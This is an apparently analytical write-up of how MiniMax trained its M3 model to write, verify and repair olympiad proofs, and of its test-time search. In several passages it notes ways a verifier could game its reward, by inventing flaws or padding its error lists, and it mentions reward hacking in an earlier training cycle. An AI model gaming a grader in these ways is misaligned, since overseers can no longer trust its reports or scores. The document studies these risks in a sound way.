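Some apparent false negatives are correct verdicts. Huang and colleagues re-examined proofs that human graders had passed but a model had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5-mini, 10 pointed to a serious error that the graders had missed, 6 concerned minor slips and 4 were baseless. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 out of 20 were baseless. This is a good reason to use strong judges, though a second opinion can also be baseless, as the false refutations in MiniMax's own check of the M2 proofs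 show.

### From scores to a better policy

Once every proof in a group has a score, training has to turn the scores into changes to the policy's parameters. MiniMax does this with CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), a method that it introduced with M1. The first step is to convert each proof's score into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of proof $i$, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the group. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For scores of 7, 5, 2 and 0, the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.69, so the advantages are about 1.30, 0.56, −0.56 and −1.30. Training makes the first two proofs more likely and the last two less likely.

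Writing long proofs takes a lot of computing time, so it pays to update the policy several times on the same batch. In the M1 experiments, MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch. After the first of them, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the proofs. CISPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid p,\, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_{i,t} \mid p,\, y_{i,<t})}$$

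$\pi$ is the probability that the policy assigns to $y_{i,t}$, the token at position $t$ in proof $i$, given the problem $p$ and the preceding tokens $y_{i,<t}$. The policy's current parameters are $\theta$, and its parameters when it wrote the proof were $\theta_{\text{old}}$. A ratio of 2 means that the token is twice as likely now as it was then.

Very large ratios would make training unstable, so CISPO clips them. The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ equals $\rho_{i,t}$ as long as that lies between $1 - \epsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1 + \epsilon_{\text{high}}$, and otherwise equals the nearer limit. Training then tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

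$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,t} A_i \cdot \operatorname{sg}(\bar\rho_{i,t}) \cdot \log q_{i,t}\right]$$

$N$ is the total number of tokens in the group's proofs, and the sum runs over every token of every proof. $q_{i,t}$ is the numerator of the ratio above, the probability that the current policy gives the token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems and the proofs written for them. The stop-gradient, $\operatorname{sg}$, makes the clipped ratio a constant during differentiation, even though it depends on $\theta$, so the gradient comes only from the logarithm of each token's probability. In effect, training pushes each token's probability up or down, and the size of the push is the clipped ratio times the proof's advantage.

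All the tokens in a proof share one advantage. If a proof has five sound steps and one gap, training pushes all six in the same direction, and it can separate good patterns from bad ones only by comparing many proofs. MiniMax preferred this to scoring individual steps, which would have required additional unreliable labels. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group gives each token equal weight, so a long proof influences the policy more than a short one, whether its advantage is positive or negative.

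### Why MiniMax clips the weight

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older and widely used method, also limits the ratio, but its limit can stop a token from affecting training. Suppose the word "Wait" had a probability of 1% when the policy wrote a proof and has 3% after the first update, so its ratio is 3. If the upper limit is 1.2 and the proof's advantage is 1.30, PPO replaces the token's contribution with 1.2 × 1.30 = 1.56. This is a constant that does not depend on the parameters, so the token has no further effect on training. CISPO instead multiplies the logarithm of the token's probability by 1.56. The logarithm depends on the parameters, so the token still affects training, but its weight is capped.

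This matters most for rare words. *MiniMax-M1* gives "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" as examples of tokens that are improbable at first and often mark a turning point in a model's reasoning. Their ratios rise quickly, so PPO-style clipping excluded them from training after the first update, and MiniMax found that its model then struggled to develop long chains of reasoning. Keeping these tokens slightly biases the direction of each update.

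The formula in the MaxProof paper also has a lower limit, and clipping would raise a token's weight if its ratio fell below that limit. MiniMax's earlier models avoided this because M1 had no effective lower limit, and the limit in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) is zero, which a ratio of probabilities cannot go below. Chen and colleagues don't give the value of $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ for M3, but setting it to 1 would make their formula the same as M2's.

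In MiniMax's own comparison, CISPO matched a rival method called DAPO in half as many training steps on problems from the AIME, an American contest with numerical answers. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) also cites an outside study in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent methods. A program can check AIME answers reliably, but when a model grades proofs, a method that learns faster from accurate rewards may also learn faster from wrong proofs that the grader accepts.

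### When the scores are almost equal

Dividing by the standard deviation has the awkward side effect of magnifying small differences when a group's scores are close together. For scores of 7, 6, 6 and 6, the average is 6.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73 for the first proof and −0.58 for each of the others. The best proof gets a larger advantage here than in the group with 7, 5, 2 and 0, although it is only one point ahead. A one-point difference in score changes the advantage by 2.31 in this group, about six times the change of 0.37 in the other.

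Even scores of 7, 6.9, 6.9 and 6.9 produce nearly the same advantages as 7, 0, 0 and 0. A judge could easily give a proof 6.9 on one reading and 7 on the next, and training would treat this inconsistency as a clear preference.

MiniMax therefore discards a whole group unless its standard deviation is above a threshold, $\tau_{\text{std}}$. Chen and colleagues say only that the threshold is small and positive. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the group with scores of 7, 6, 6 and 6, while 0.4 would keep it. The effect of the threshold also depends on the reward scale, which runs from 0 to 7 in the paper and from 0 to 1 in the blog post. Dividing every score by 7 leaves the advantages practically unchanged but shrinks the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.06, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep the group on the 0 to 7 scale and drop it on the 0 to 1 scale. Anyone reproducing the training would have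 to find a suitable value by experiment.

The filter removes small disagreements, which are the most likely to be noise, but it doesn't remove large mistakes. If three proofs deserve 0 and get 0, and a fourth deserves 0 but gets 7, the standard deviation is about 3.0 and the group easily passes the filter. The false positive then has an advantage of 1.73.

A false negative can do harm in the same way. Suppose four proofs deserve 7, 2, 2 and 2, but one judge wrongly rejects the correct proof, and the lowest-score rule turns its 7 into a 0. The average is now 1.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so the correct proof gets an advantage of −1.73 and the three weak ones get 0.58 each. Training then pushes the policy away from the only correct proof in the group and towards the others, whereas Chen and colleagues describe a false negative as a discarded candidate. The damage is limited only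 because the policy will also train on many groups that the judges grade correctly.

Scoring every proof too low by the same amount does no harm. If the lowest-score rule took one point off every proof in a group, the group's average would also drop by one point, and the advantages would stay the same. Harsh grading changes the advantages only when it lowers some proofs' scores more than others.

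### The training problems

The problems come from public olympiad-style sources. For each one, MiniMax stores the statement, a complete human-written solution, the branch of mathematics, the main technique and the rubric. The solutions usually come from comments on internet forums, according to Chen and colleagues' blog post. An error in a forum solution can pass into the rubric and mislead both judges that use it, which is another way for the judges to share a mistake. Only the third judge might then catch a proof that repeats the error, and a correct proof could lose marks from the other two.

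MiniMax removed the contests and benchmarks it planned to use for testing, along with near-duplicates of their problems. It then filtered by difficulty, using its previous model, M2.7, as a baseline. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that M2.7 scored 94.2% on the 2026 AIME, so it was already strong on problems with numerical answers. MiniMax dropped any problem that M2.7 solved reliably, because the model learns nothing from a group of proofs that all deserve full marks. Problems that are too hard do little harm, because the standard-deviation filter discards any group in which every attempt scores zero, and only the computing time is lost.

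In the last two steps, MiniMax balanced the problems across algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and reduced the share that depend on the most common techniques. Otherwise, a policy could raise its average score considerably by perfecting a few standard methods. MiniMax wanted to keep rare techniques in the set without making the mixture even, because real contests use a few techniques very often and many others rarely.

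MiniMax chose problems more strictly for M1. It left out proof problems, and also yes-or-no questions, because a model can guess the answer. M3's training needs proof problems. Chen and colleagues mention no filter for yes-or-no questions, and three of their four published examples from the M2 run are yes-or-no questions. They also mention no filter for problems that depend on a missing picture, such as the tile problem. The standard-deviation filter will probably discard such a problem, since all its proofs should score close to zero, but only if at least one judge detects the guessed shape in every proof where the policy guessed it.

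## How does the model learn to find errors and repair proofs?

In a contest, M3 has to check its own proofs, without the outside judges that graded them in training. This takes more than skill at writing proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same answer tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. MiniMax therefore used separate specialist models for checking and repair, the Verifier Expert and the Fixer Expert.

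### Errors first, verdict last

The Verifier Expert first assesses the proof step by step, then gives a numbered list of errors (or "none"), and finally gives one of four verdicts: "no_errors", "minor_gaps", "has_errors" or "fundamentally_wrong". The order matters because each token a language model writes depends on the text before it. Listing the errors first lets the model base its verdict on them, instead of writing a list to fit a verdict it has already given.

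Chen and colleagues rejected the more obvious task of predicting a score from 0 to 7. A model can get fairly good at that by learning which text tends to get which scores, without working out where a proof fails. Predicting only the verdict has the same weakness, and neither a score nor a verdict identifies what the Fixer Expert should repair. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a related loophole, in which a verifier rewarded only for predicting the right score can get full reward on a flawed proof while inventing the flaws it reports.

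Models that check proofs often reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench*, 11 models checked university-level proofs. Their average success on flawed proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if the stated reason was also right. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. The checker in *FaithSieve* (2026), which also draws on formal evidence, caught 189 of 197 flawed olympiad proofs but misidentified where the first error was in 43 of them.

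The verdict can contradict the error list. The format allows a model to list a serious error and then choose "no_errors", and the same list could go with any of the three unfavourable verdicts. Training can make such mismatches rarer but can't rule them out, so Chen and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the verdict and the list cannot diverge because one is a function of the other.

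A capable verifier may also fill a gap in a proof instead of reporting it. For example, if a proof says "the *n* + 1 case follows after simplification", the verifier may work out the missing algebra and accept the step as if the algebra were on the page. In their blog post, Chen and colleagues describe a prompt rule to prevent this, which requires the verifier to separate what the proof contains from what it inferred itself. They credit the rule with some of the largest gains in practice, but they give no figures, and the rule doesn't appear in the prompt outline they published.

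### What the reward pays for

MiniMax trains the Verifier Expert by reinforcement learning, starting from the M3 base model. The reward is

$$R = 0.7 \cdot R_{\text{error}} + 0.3 \cdot R_{\text{verdict}}$$

A frontier model calculates $R_{\text{error}}$ by comparing the Verifier Expert's list of errors with a reference list from the proof training. Half of this score is for pointing to the right step and half is for describing the right kind of failure. $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the reference, 0.5 if it is one level away on the four-level scale, and 0 if it is further away.

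For the odd-number proof that checks *n* = 1 and then skips the algebra, the reference critique locates the error in the induction step, describes it as missing algebra, and gives the verdict "has_errors". Suppose the Verifier Expert also answers "has_errors", but the only error it reports is that the proof never checks *n* = 1. Both the location and the description are wrong, so the reward is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, whereas a reward for the verdict alone would have been 1.

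| Error named | Verdict given | $R_{\text{error}}$ | $R_{\text{verdict}}$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no_errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *n* = 1 is unchecked | has_errors | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Induction step has a sign error | has_errors | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Induction step lacks its algebra | fundamentally_wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Induction step lacks its algebra | has_errors | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

DeepSeek's reward is harsher on invented errors because it multiplies the score for the verdict by the score for the analysis, so a right verdict with a worthless analysis gets no reward. After DeepSeek added the second factor, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as graded by a model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. *AdvancedMathBench* compared rewarding the verdict alone with rewarding both the verdict and the reasons. Rewarding both raised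 the share of flawed proofs caught from 67.3% to 72.1%, with almost no change in the share of correct proofs accepted. The comparison used only 94 proofs, so the difference is only a handful of proofs. Still, both results support MiniMax's choice, for which Chen and colleagues report no comparison of their own.

When the verifier suspects a flaw but can't find it, the reward may favour accepting a proof that is probably wrong, which is the mistake MiniMax most wants to avoid. Suppose a proof has a 25% chance of being correct and a 75% chance of deserving "has_errors". Chen and colleagues don't say how writing "none" on a correct proof is scored, but it seems natural that it would earn the full error score. Accepting the proof would then earn 0.25 on average, while rejecting it with a wrong guess at the error would earn 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.225. If the reward depended only on the verdict, rejecting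 the proof would earn 0.75.

The problem disappears if the verifier can at least guess the right step, because rejecting the proof then earns about 0.49. It may also be small in practice. DeepSeek's reward gives even less when the verifier correctly suspects a proof but gives the wrong reason, yet its verifier's scores did not become less accurate.

A verifier could also exploit the scoring by listing many errors. Chen and colleagues mention no penalty for extra entries. If the model that compares the lists ignores them, a verifier can improve its chances of a match by listing ten errors for every flawed proof, and the Fixer Expert would then be given false errors to repair.

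### Critiques left over from the proof training

The training verifier had already produced an analysis, a list of errors and a verdict for every proof it graded, in the format that the Verifier Expert has to learn, so MiniMax only had to collect them. Chen and colleagues describe the data as almost free, which is fair if one excludes the outside models' original grading, which had already been done for the proof training. MiniMax put all the proofs of a given problem in the same training, validation or test set, so the Verifier Expert could not do well on the test set by remembering the problems.

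Three judges scored each proof, and MiniMax kept the critique from the judge that gave the lowest score. If the scores were 7, 7 and 3, the reward was 3, and only the third judge's critique explains it. The other two critiques would probably report no errors.

This choice discards some correct criticism. Suppose one judge gives 2 points because of a gap in step 3, and another gives 3 points because of a false claim in step 5. The reference list then contains only the gap in step 3, so a Verifier Expert that finds the false claim in step 5 gets no credit for it. Combining the lists would avoid this but would also bring in every judge's false complaints.

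"No_errors" and "has_errors" made up about 65% of the verdicts. MiniMax balanced the four classes because a model trained on few examples of "minor_gaps" can get most of its reward without learning to recognize them. If the balanced classes were equal in size, three quarters of the examples were flawed proofs.

*AdvancedMathBench* shows that the mix of correct and flawed proofs in the training data strongly affects the verifier. Adding difficult proofs, most of them flawed, made the verifier stricter, and it accepted only 56.8% of correct proofs. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as correct examples. The verifier then accepted 81.4% of correct proofs, while the share of flawed proofs it caught fell only from 79.8% to 77.0%. MiniMax could have used its Fixer Expert's successful repairs in the same way,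 but *MaxProof* doesn't mention this.

### Inherited mistakes

The Verifier Expert learns to agree with the harshest of the three judges, even when that judge is wrong. In the M2 cycle, a judge rejected the coin proof partly because it falsely claimed that 2⁵ + 1 is divisible by 2011. If a judge made the same claim about a correct proof in the M3 training data, the claim would become the reference error. If the reference verdict was "fundamentally_wrong", the Verifier Expert would then earn full reward for repeating the false claim and nothing for correctly accepting the proof.

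Taking the lowest score makes such cases more common. In the earlier example with three independent judges, this rule rejected 27.1% of correct proofs, and each of those would come with a false critique. These critiques make up a larger share of the data when more of the proofs are correct. About 3% of the rejected proofs are correct if there are 100 correct proofs and 900 flawed ones, compared with about 21% if there are 500 of each.

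Frontier models' mistakes have a pattern, so they could do more damage than random mistakes, which the Verifier Expert can't learn to predict. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected valid proofs 95 times in *AdvancedMathBench*. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A model can easily learn that habit by imitation. But many of the judges' harshest critiques may be right, as strong models' rejections often were in the review by Huang and colleagues.

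Before training on critiques that report a problem, DeepSeek uses several model calls to review each one. The lowest score becomes the proof's label only if the review confirms enough of the critiques that gave that score. If the review confirms none of the reported problems, DeepSeek labels the proof correct. Otherwise, it discards the proof or sends it to human experts. Chen and colleagues describe no such step.

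The judges' false positives also carry over to the Verifier Expert. If all three outside judges miss a certain kind of flaw, the Verifier Expert learns to answer "no_errors" to the same proofs that earned the Proof Expert full marks. Chen and colleagues present the shared standard as an advantage because the two experts agree on what counts as a good proof. But it also makes the Verifier Expert least likely to catch the flaws that training has taught the Proof Expert to produce.

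The Verifier Expert may also have less information than its teachers had. The published outline of its prompt has a slot for a reference solution, but in the search algorithm the verifier receives only the problem and the proof, as it would have to in a real exam. Chen and colleagues don't say whether it trained with reference solutions. If it did, it would have to work without them during the search, when it is most needed.

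Test results would settle much of this. MiniMax set aside test problems for the Verifier Expert but published no figures on how accurately the model judges proofs or identifies errors.

### Is it really that fast?

MiniMax says it trained its own verifier partly for speed. Chen and colleagues report that the Verifier Expert takes hundreds of milliseconds per proof, while the outside judges take seconds or tens of seconds. It is hard to see how the verifier could write a step-by-step assessment in that time. Artificial Analysis lists MiniMax-M3's output speed as 108 tokens a second, which is about 54 tokens, or roughly 40 words, in half a second. At that speed, a 500-token assessment would take nearly 5 seconds, even with no hidden reasoning beforehand.

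MiniMax's own servers may be faster than the public services that Artificial Analysis measured. The figure could also be an average over many proofs. A cluster that runs 100 checks at once, each taking 50 seconds, finishes one every half second on average. That would save time overall, but each critique would still take 50 seconds.

Chen and colleagues also justify the need for speed by saying that the search has to score thousands of candidates per problem, but with their settings it produces at most 112 and checks each four times, for at most 448 checks. Outside judges could handle that number, though the result would then no longer be the work of M3 alone.

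### Learning to repair

The Fixer Expert receives a problem, a flawed proof and a critique of that proof, and must write a corrected version. Its instructions are to fix every error in the critique and only those errors. For the odd-number proof, it would keep the check of *n* = 1 and add the line *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². This task is closer to PATCH, which the search uses to repair listed errors, than to REWRITE, which tries a different route.

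The training examples for repair come from the same source as the Verifier Expert's. Any proof with a verdict other than "no_errors" already has a critique attached, so it can serve as a repair exercise. MiniMax has the Proof Expert write several corrections for each exercise, grades them with the training verifier, and discards the failures. It then trains the Proof Expert for a few more passes on the remaining corrections. In this method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model learns only by imitating successful attempts, whereas in reinforcement learning failed attempts also affect it.

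The quality of the surviving examples depends on how often the Proof Expert succeeds. Suppose, as in the earlier example of judges with a shared blind spot, that the training verifier accepts about 73% of correct proofs and 5% of flawed ones. If half of 1,000 attempted repairs are correct, it accepts about 365 correct repairs and 25 flawed ones, so about 6% of the training examples are flawed. If only 20 of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts about 15 correct repairs and 49 flawed ones, so more than three quarters of the examples are flawed. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of repairs passed, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

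MaxProof also says that the filter guarantees examples of successful repair, but even a perfect verifier would guarantee only that the new proof is correct. The Proof Expert is good at writing proofs from scratch, so it could ignore both the old proof and the critique, write a fresh solution, and pass. MiniMax could have measured this by withholding the critique from some attempts and comparing the success rates. If the critique is false and the old proof was already correct, the surviving "repair" may be a near copy that happened to get better grades, or a longer version that spells out a step the harsh judge required.

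The paper and the blog post describe the filter differently. In the paper, Chen and colleagues keep only corrections with the verdict "no_errors" and stress that a partial improvement is not enough. According to the blog post, corrections that improve to "minor_gaps" are kept too. The looser rule would supply more examples, especially for hard problems, where turning a hopeless proof into a nearly complete one is useful practice. But it would also teach the Fixer Expert to leave small gaps, although the search needs proofs that earn full marks. It would let more hand-waving through as well. If the judge counts "after simplification" as a minor gap, only the strict rule would reject the correction.

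In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), NVIDIA trained for the same skills without a separate expert for each. It fine-tuned one model in a single round on proofs, verifiers' assessments, and revisions based on feedback, so the model learned to write, check and repair proofs.

### Three experts in one model

MiniMax merged its three experts into M3, which has one set of weights and performs each expert's role when given the corresponding prompt. How MiniMax did this is unclear. The paper describes the result as a merged model, while the blog post says that M3's "final merged training" used all three experts. MiniMax's announcement of M3 doesn't mention the experts.

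MiniMax may have merged the experts by averaging their parameters, which takes little computing time. This is plausible for M3 because the Proof Expert and the Verifier Expert both started from the M3 base model, and the Fixer Expert started from the Proof Expert. MiniMax may instead have used distillation, in which one model trains to reproduce what the experts do. The phrase "merged training" suggests at least some further training, but it fits either method.

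Averaging can lose much of what the experts learned. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), averaging kept 74% of one specialist's gain and about a third of the gains in three other areas. In two more areas, the merged model did worse than the model before specialization. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect", in which improving one skill makes another worse. KAT-Coder's developers used distillation instead. The combined model writes an answer, and the expert for that subject gives feedback on each token.

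Other results are much better. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that averaging kept 99.0% of the specialists' gains in a model with 8 billion parameters and 87.3% in one with 1.7 billion. If larger models merge better, M3, with 428 billion parameters, should do well. However, merging in that study also worked better when the specialists' subjects overlapped less (96.6% against 87.9%), and MiniMax's three experts all work on olympiad proofs.

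Merging could also weaken some roles more than others. If it weakened checking more than writing, M3 would produce good proofs but fail to recognize them. MiniMax could have measured this by giving each expert and the merged model the same test, but it published M3 proof scores only for the merged model.

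## How does the search turn many attempts into one proof?

On a contest problem, M3 writes proofs, checks them, revises them and compares the best ones. Chen and colleagues set out the procedure as a 23-line algorithm, which would also work with a separate model for each of the four tasks. The drawback of using one model for everything is that if M3 uses a false lemma when it writes a proof, it may well accept the same lemma when it checks the proof. Much of the algorithm is designed to limit the damage from such mistakes.

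### The first 32 proofs

M3 first writes 32 proofs, each without seeing the others. They differ because M3 picks each token partly at random. It then checks each proof four times. The search ranks proofs by fitness, which is the lowest of a proof's four scores, and keeps the critique that came with that score. As in training, using the lowest score guards against false positives, which here could take up several rounds of revision and might even become the submitted answer.

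Strict scoring does less harm in the search than in training, where a wrong rejection can push the policy away from good work. The search keeps every candidate in an archive, including wrongly rejected proofs, so a correct proof with a low score can still reach the final comparison if few others score higher.

It is unclear how four checks produce a fitness score. The verifier prompt in the paper asks for one of four verdicts, from "no_errors" to "fundamentally_wrong", not a number, but the algorithm uses a scale that goes up to 7. In their blog post, Chen and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1 and count a proof as perfect if all four checks return "no_errors", but they give no rule for the other verdicts. If each verdict stood for one number, fitness could take only four values. Many of the 32 proofs would then tie, and the search would need another way to choose between them.

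M3 also summarizes each proof in one sentence that gives the proof's approach and main problem. For the odd-number proof that skips the algebra, the summary might be "Induction on *n*, but the step to *n* + 1 has no argument." The summaries let M3 use the whole archive in later rounds without rereading dozens of proofs.

### Choosing what to revise

The search runs for up to ten rounds, and each round starts with four "parents", the proofs that M3 will revise. The search picks the proofs with the highest fitness, but never two that begin with the same long stretch of text. Without this rule, all four parents could be near-copies of one proof, and M3 would spend the whole round revising a single argument.

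Comparing openings is a crude test. It treats two versions of the same argument as different if their first sentences differ, and it may treat two different arguments as the same if both start by restating the problem at length. Chen and colleagues say they only wanted to avoid near-duplicates, and they don't specify how long the shared opening must be. The rule probably works best on a proof and its repaired version, because a repair often leaves the opening unchanged.

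M3 never revises a proof that the verifier gave a perfect score. The verifier found nothing to fix, so any change is more likely to add an error than to remove one. The rule also helps when the perfect score is a mistake, because the proof has no revised versions that could inherit its error. However, the proof's summary is still included in M3's input when it revises other proofs.

The search can choose the same parents again. If all eight new proofs in a round score lower than their parents, the next round starts from the same four. M3 will produce different revisions because of the random sampling and the eight additional summaries, but a search could spend all ten rounds revising the same four proofs.

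### PATCH and REWRITE

M3 revises each parent in two ways. PATCH fixes the errors identified in the critique and keeps the rest of the proof. REWRITE looks for a different way to prove the result. For the odd-number proof, PATCH would add the missing line of algebra, while REWRITE might replace the induction with an argument that cuts a square of dots into L-shaped strips.

M3 always tries both PATCH and REWRITE, so it doesn't have to determine whether a proof needs a small repair or a new approach. With only PATCH, it might keep revising an argument that can never work, and with only REWRITE, it might discard a proof that needed one more line. A bad revision wastes some computing time, but the parent proof stays in the archive.

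PATCH depends heavily on the critique, and the search keeps only one of the four critiques, so an error noted only in the others has to wait for a later round to be fixed. The rule that the verifier must not fill gaps in a proof also matters here, because PATCH may leave a gap in every later version if no critique mentions it.

For REWRITE, the algorithm gives M3 the parent and the summaries of the other candidates, but not the critique or the parent's own summary. The prompt still instructs M3 to treat the parent's flaws as evidence that its approach won't work, so M3 has to find the flaws itself or assume they exist. Leaving out the critique may be sensible, since a list of errors could prompt M3 to repair the parent instead of trying a new approach. But if the verifier was wrong and the parent is correct, the prompt directs M3 away from an approach that works.

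The paper is inconsistent about what M3 sees during PATCH. In the algorithm and the main text, M3 gets the other candidates' summaries, but the printed PATCH prompt has no place for them. The printed prompts are only outlines, so Chen and colleagues may have left this part out. Anyone rebuilding the search has to decide whether to include the summaries. They can give M3 a useful idea from another attempt or show that several proofs failed for the same reason. They can also spread a mistake, for instance if a summary presents a false lemma as a promising approach.

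### Two perfect proofs

Before each round, the search checks the archive for perfect proofs and goes straight to the final tournament if there are at least two, since a single one might be a false positive. NVIDIA's search in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* has a looser rule. It uses three versions of a model to write proofs, and each version stops as soon as the verifier accepts one of its proofs. The others finish the current round, so the search ends with up to three finalists.

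Requiring two perfect proofs gives only limited protection against false positives, because the search generates so many proofs. Suppose M3 can't solve a problem, so all its proofs are flawed, and each has a 1% chance of passing all four checks. If these chances are independent, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the first 32 proofs passes, but only a 4% chance that at least two do. Over a full run of 112 proofs, these figures rise to 68% and 31%. Two false positives can end the search too early on a problem that M3 could have solved with more rounds.

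The two proofs may share an error, because both can be revisions of the same parent. Neither can be a revision of the other, since perfect proofs never become parents. Suppose the parent has a gap in step 3, noted in the critique, and a false claim in step 5, which M3 misses every time. In round 4, PATCH fills the gap, and the new proof gets a perfect score. The parent is still eligible, so in round 5 the search may pick it again, and PATCH may produce a second "perfect" proof with the same false claim. The search then stops, although the second acceptance adds almost no evidence that the proof is correct.

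Two proofs from the first batch have no common parent, but the same model wrote both and may have made the same mistake twice. Their agreement is stronger evidence that they are correct if they take different approaches. Since the summaries already record each proof's approach, MiniMax could have required two perfect proofs with different approaches before stopping.

### The final tournament

M3 chooses which proof to submit by running a knockout tournament among the four candidates with the highest fitness. In each match, M3 compares two proofs and votes three times on which is more correct, and the majority decides.

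The tournament is meant for proofs whose scores are too close to be useful. Two proofs may both have a fitness of 6, but a side-by-side comparison by M3 may show that one proves a lemma the other only assumes. Fitness decides which proofs enter the tournament, but once they are in, a proof with a fitness of 7 has no advantage over one with a fitness of 3. So if a search ends after ten rounds with a single perfect proof, that proof can lose to a weaker one. On Problem 2 of USAMO 2026, the tournament picked a 2-point proof although the archive contained one worth 6.

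The paper and the blog post differ on which proofs become finalists after an early stop. In the paper, the finalists are always the top four, so two perfect proofs may compete with two imperfect ones. In the blog post, only the perfect proofs become finalists, which is safer because M3 then can't vote for a proof in which it has already found errors.

Three votes per match make the result more reliable only if M3 doesn't repeat its mistakes. Suppose each vote has a 70% chance of favouring the better proof. If the votes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. A single correct proof among the four finalists must win two matches, so its chance of winning both is 61%. If M3 gives the same answer all three times, the extra votes add nothing, and the chance is 49%. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) also uses a knockout with majority votes, but each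 vote comes from a verifier that judges a different aspect of the solutions, which should make repeated errors less likely. MaxProof's votes all come from M3, and the MaxProof paper doesn't include the prompt, so it is unclear whether the order of the two proofs changes between votes.

The pairings can matter too. If the votes are independent and two of the four proofs are correct, a correct proof wins 88% of the time when the two start in different semi-finals. This falls to 78% when they meet in a semi-final, because only one of them can reach the final. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they arrange the pairings.

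A knockout among *n* proofs takes *n* − 1 comparisons, far fewer than comparing every pair, but *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* notes that it is less accurate. Using fewer comparisons was worthwhile in that study because it started with 256 proofs. A knockout cut these to 16, and a judge then scored each one 32 times. MaxProof scores the proofs first and has only four left for the tournament. Comparing every pair would take 18 votes instead of 9, which hardly matters in a search with hundreds of model calls.

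Better scoring might help more than a tournament. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a strong model that scored each proof separately chose better proofs than either a knockout or a comparison of every pair. That model had extra context, while M3's verifier, according to the algorithm, gets only the problem and the proof. NVIDIA also relies on scores for its final choice. Its prompt during the search is designed to produce useful criticism, so it switches to a separate prompt for scoring from 0 to 7, and three versions of its model score every finalist.

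### What a full run costs

If the search never stops early, it makes 681 model calls for one problem.

| Stage | Proofs | Checks | Summaries | Votes | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 32 | 128 | 32 | 0 | 192 |
| Ten rounds, 48 calls each | 80 | 320 | 80 | 0 | 480 |
| Tournament | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 112 | 448 | 112 | 9 | 681 |

About two thirds of the calls are checks. A search that finds two perfect proofs in the first batch needs at most 201 calls.

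Each call can produce up to 256,000 tokens, so the upper limit for one problem is about 174 million. VentureBeat reported a discounted launch price for M3 of $1.20 per million output tokens. At that price, the maximum output would cost about $209, plus a few dollars for the text that M3 reads. The real cost is probably much lower, since a one-sentence summary shouldn't need nearly that many tokens per call. If calls averaged 30,000 tokens, the output would cost about $25.

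Running time could be a bigger problem. M3 can write all 32 proofs at once, but it can't check a proof before writing it, and each round has to wait for the one before. A full run has 35 stages that must happen in order: three for the first batch, three for each round and two for the tournament. At the 108 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured, a call that used its whole token allowance would take about 40 minutes, and 35 of them in a row would take almost a day. Human contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. Chen and colleagues give no running times.

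### Is this evolution?

In their blog post, Chen and colleagues describe MaxProof as a standard evolutionary search. Such a search keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of the best ones, and repeats this over many generations. Several parts of MaxProof fit the usual evolutionary terms only loosely.

| Term | Usual meaning | In MaxProof |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A group in which new candidates replace old ones | An archive that only grows |
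| Mutation | A random change | A deliberate revision by M3 |
| Crossover | Combining parts of two parents | Reading summaries of other proofs |
| Elitism | Carrying the best candidates over unchanged | Keeping perfect proofs but not revising them |
| Tournament selection | Choosing parents through small contests | Choosing the final answer |

The comparison to evolutionary algorithms helps explain why the search keeps many candidates instead of committing to one early. But those algorithms often make many random changes that each take little compute, then keep the few that help. MaxProof makes at most 80 revisions, and each takes six calls to write, check and summarize. With so few revisions, it depends on M3's ability to identify what is wrong with a proof and fix it.

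Fitness is also less dependable than in many evolutionary searches, where a program can measure it directly. In MaxProof, M3 itself scores the proofs, so selection can favour incorrect proofs that M3 scores highly over correct ones. This resembles the reward hacking in the M2 cycle, though on a much smaller scale, because the search lasts at most ten rounds and doesn't change the model's parameters.

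### From 1 point to 7 on IMO 2025 Problem 1

The first problem of IMO 2025 is about a triangular grid with *n* points along each side, where *n* is at least 3. A set of *n* different straight lines covers all the points. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle, and contestants must find every possible number of sunny lines in such a set. The answer is 0, 1 or 3.

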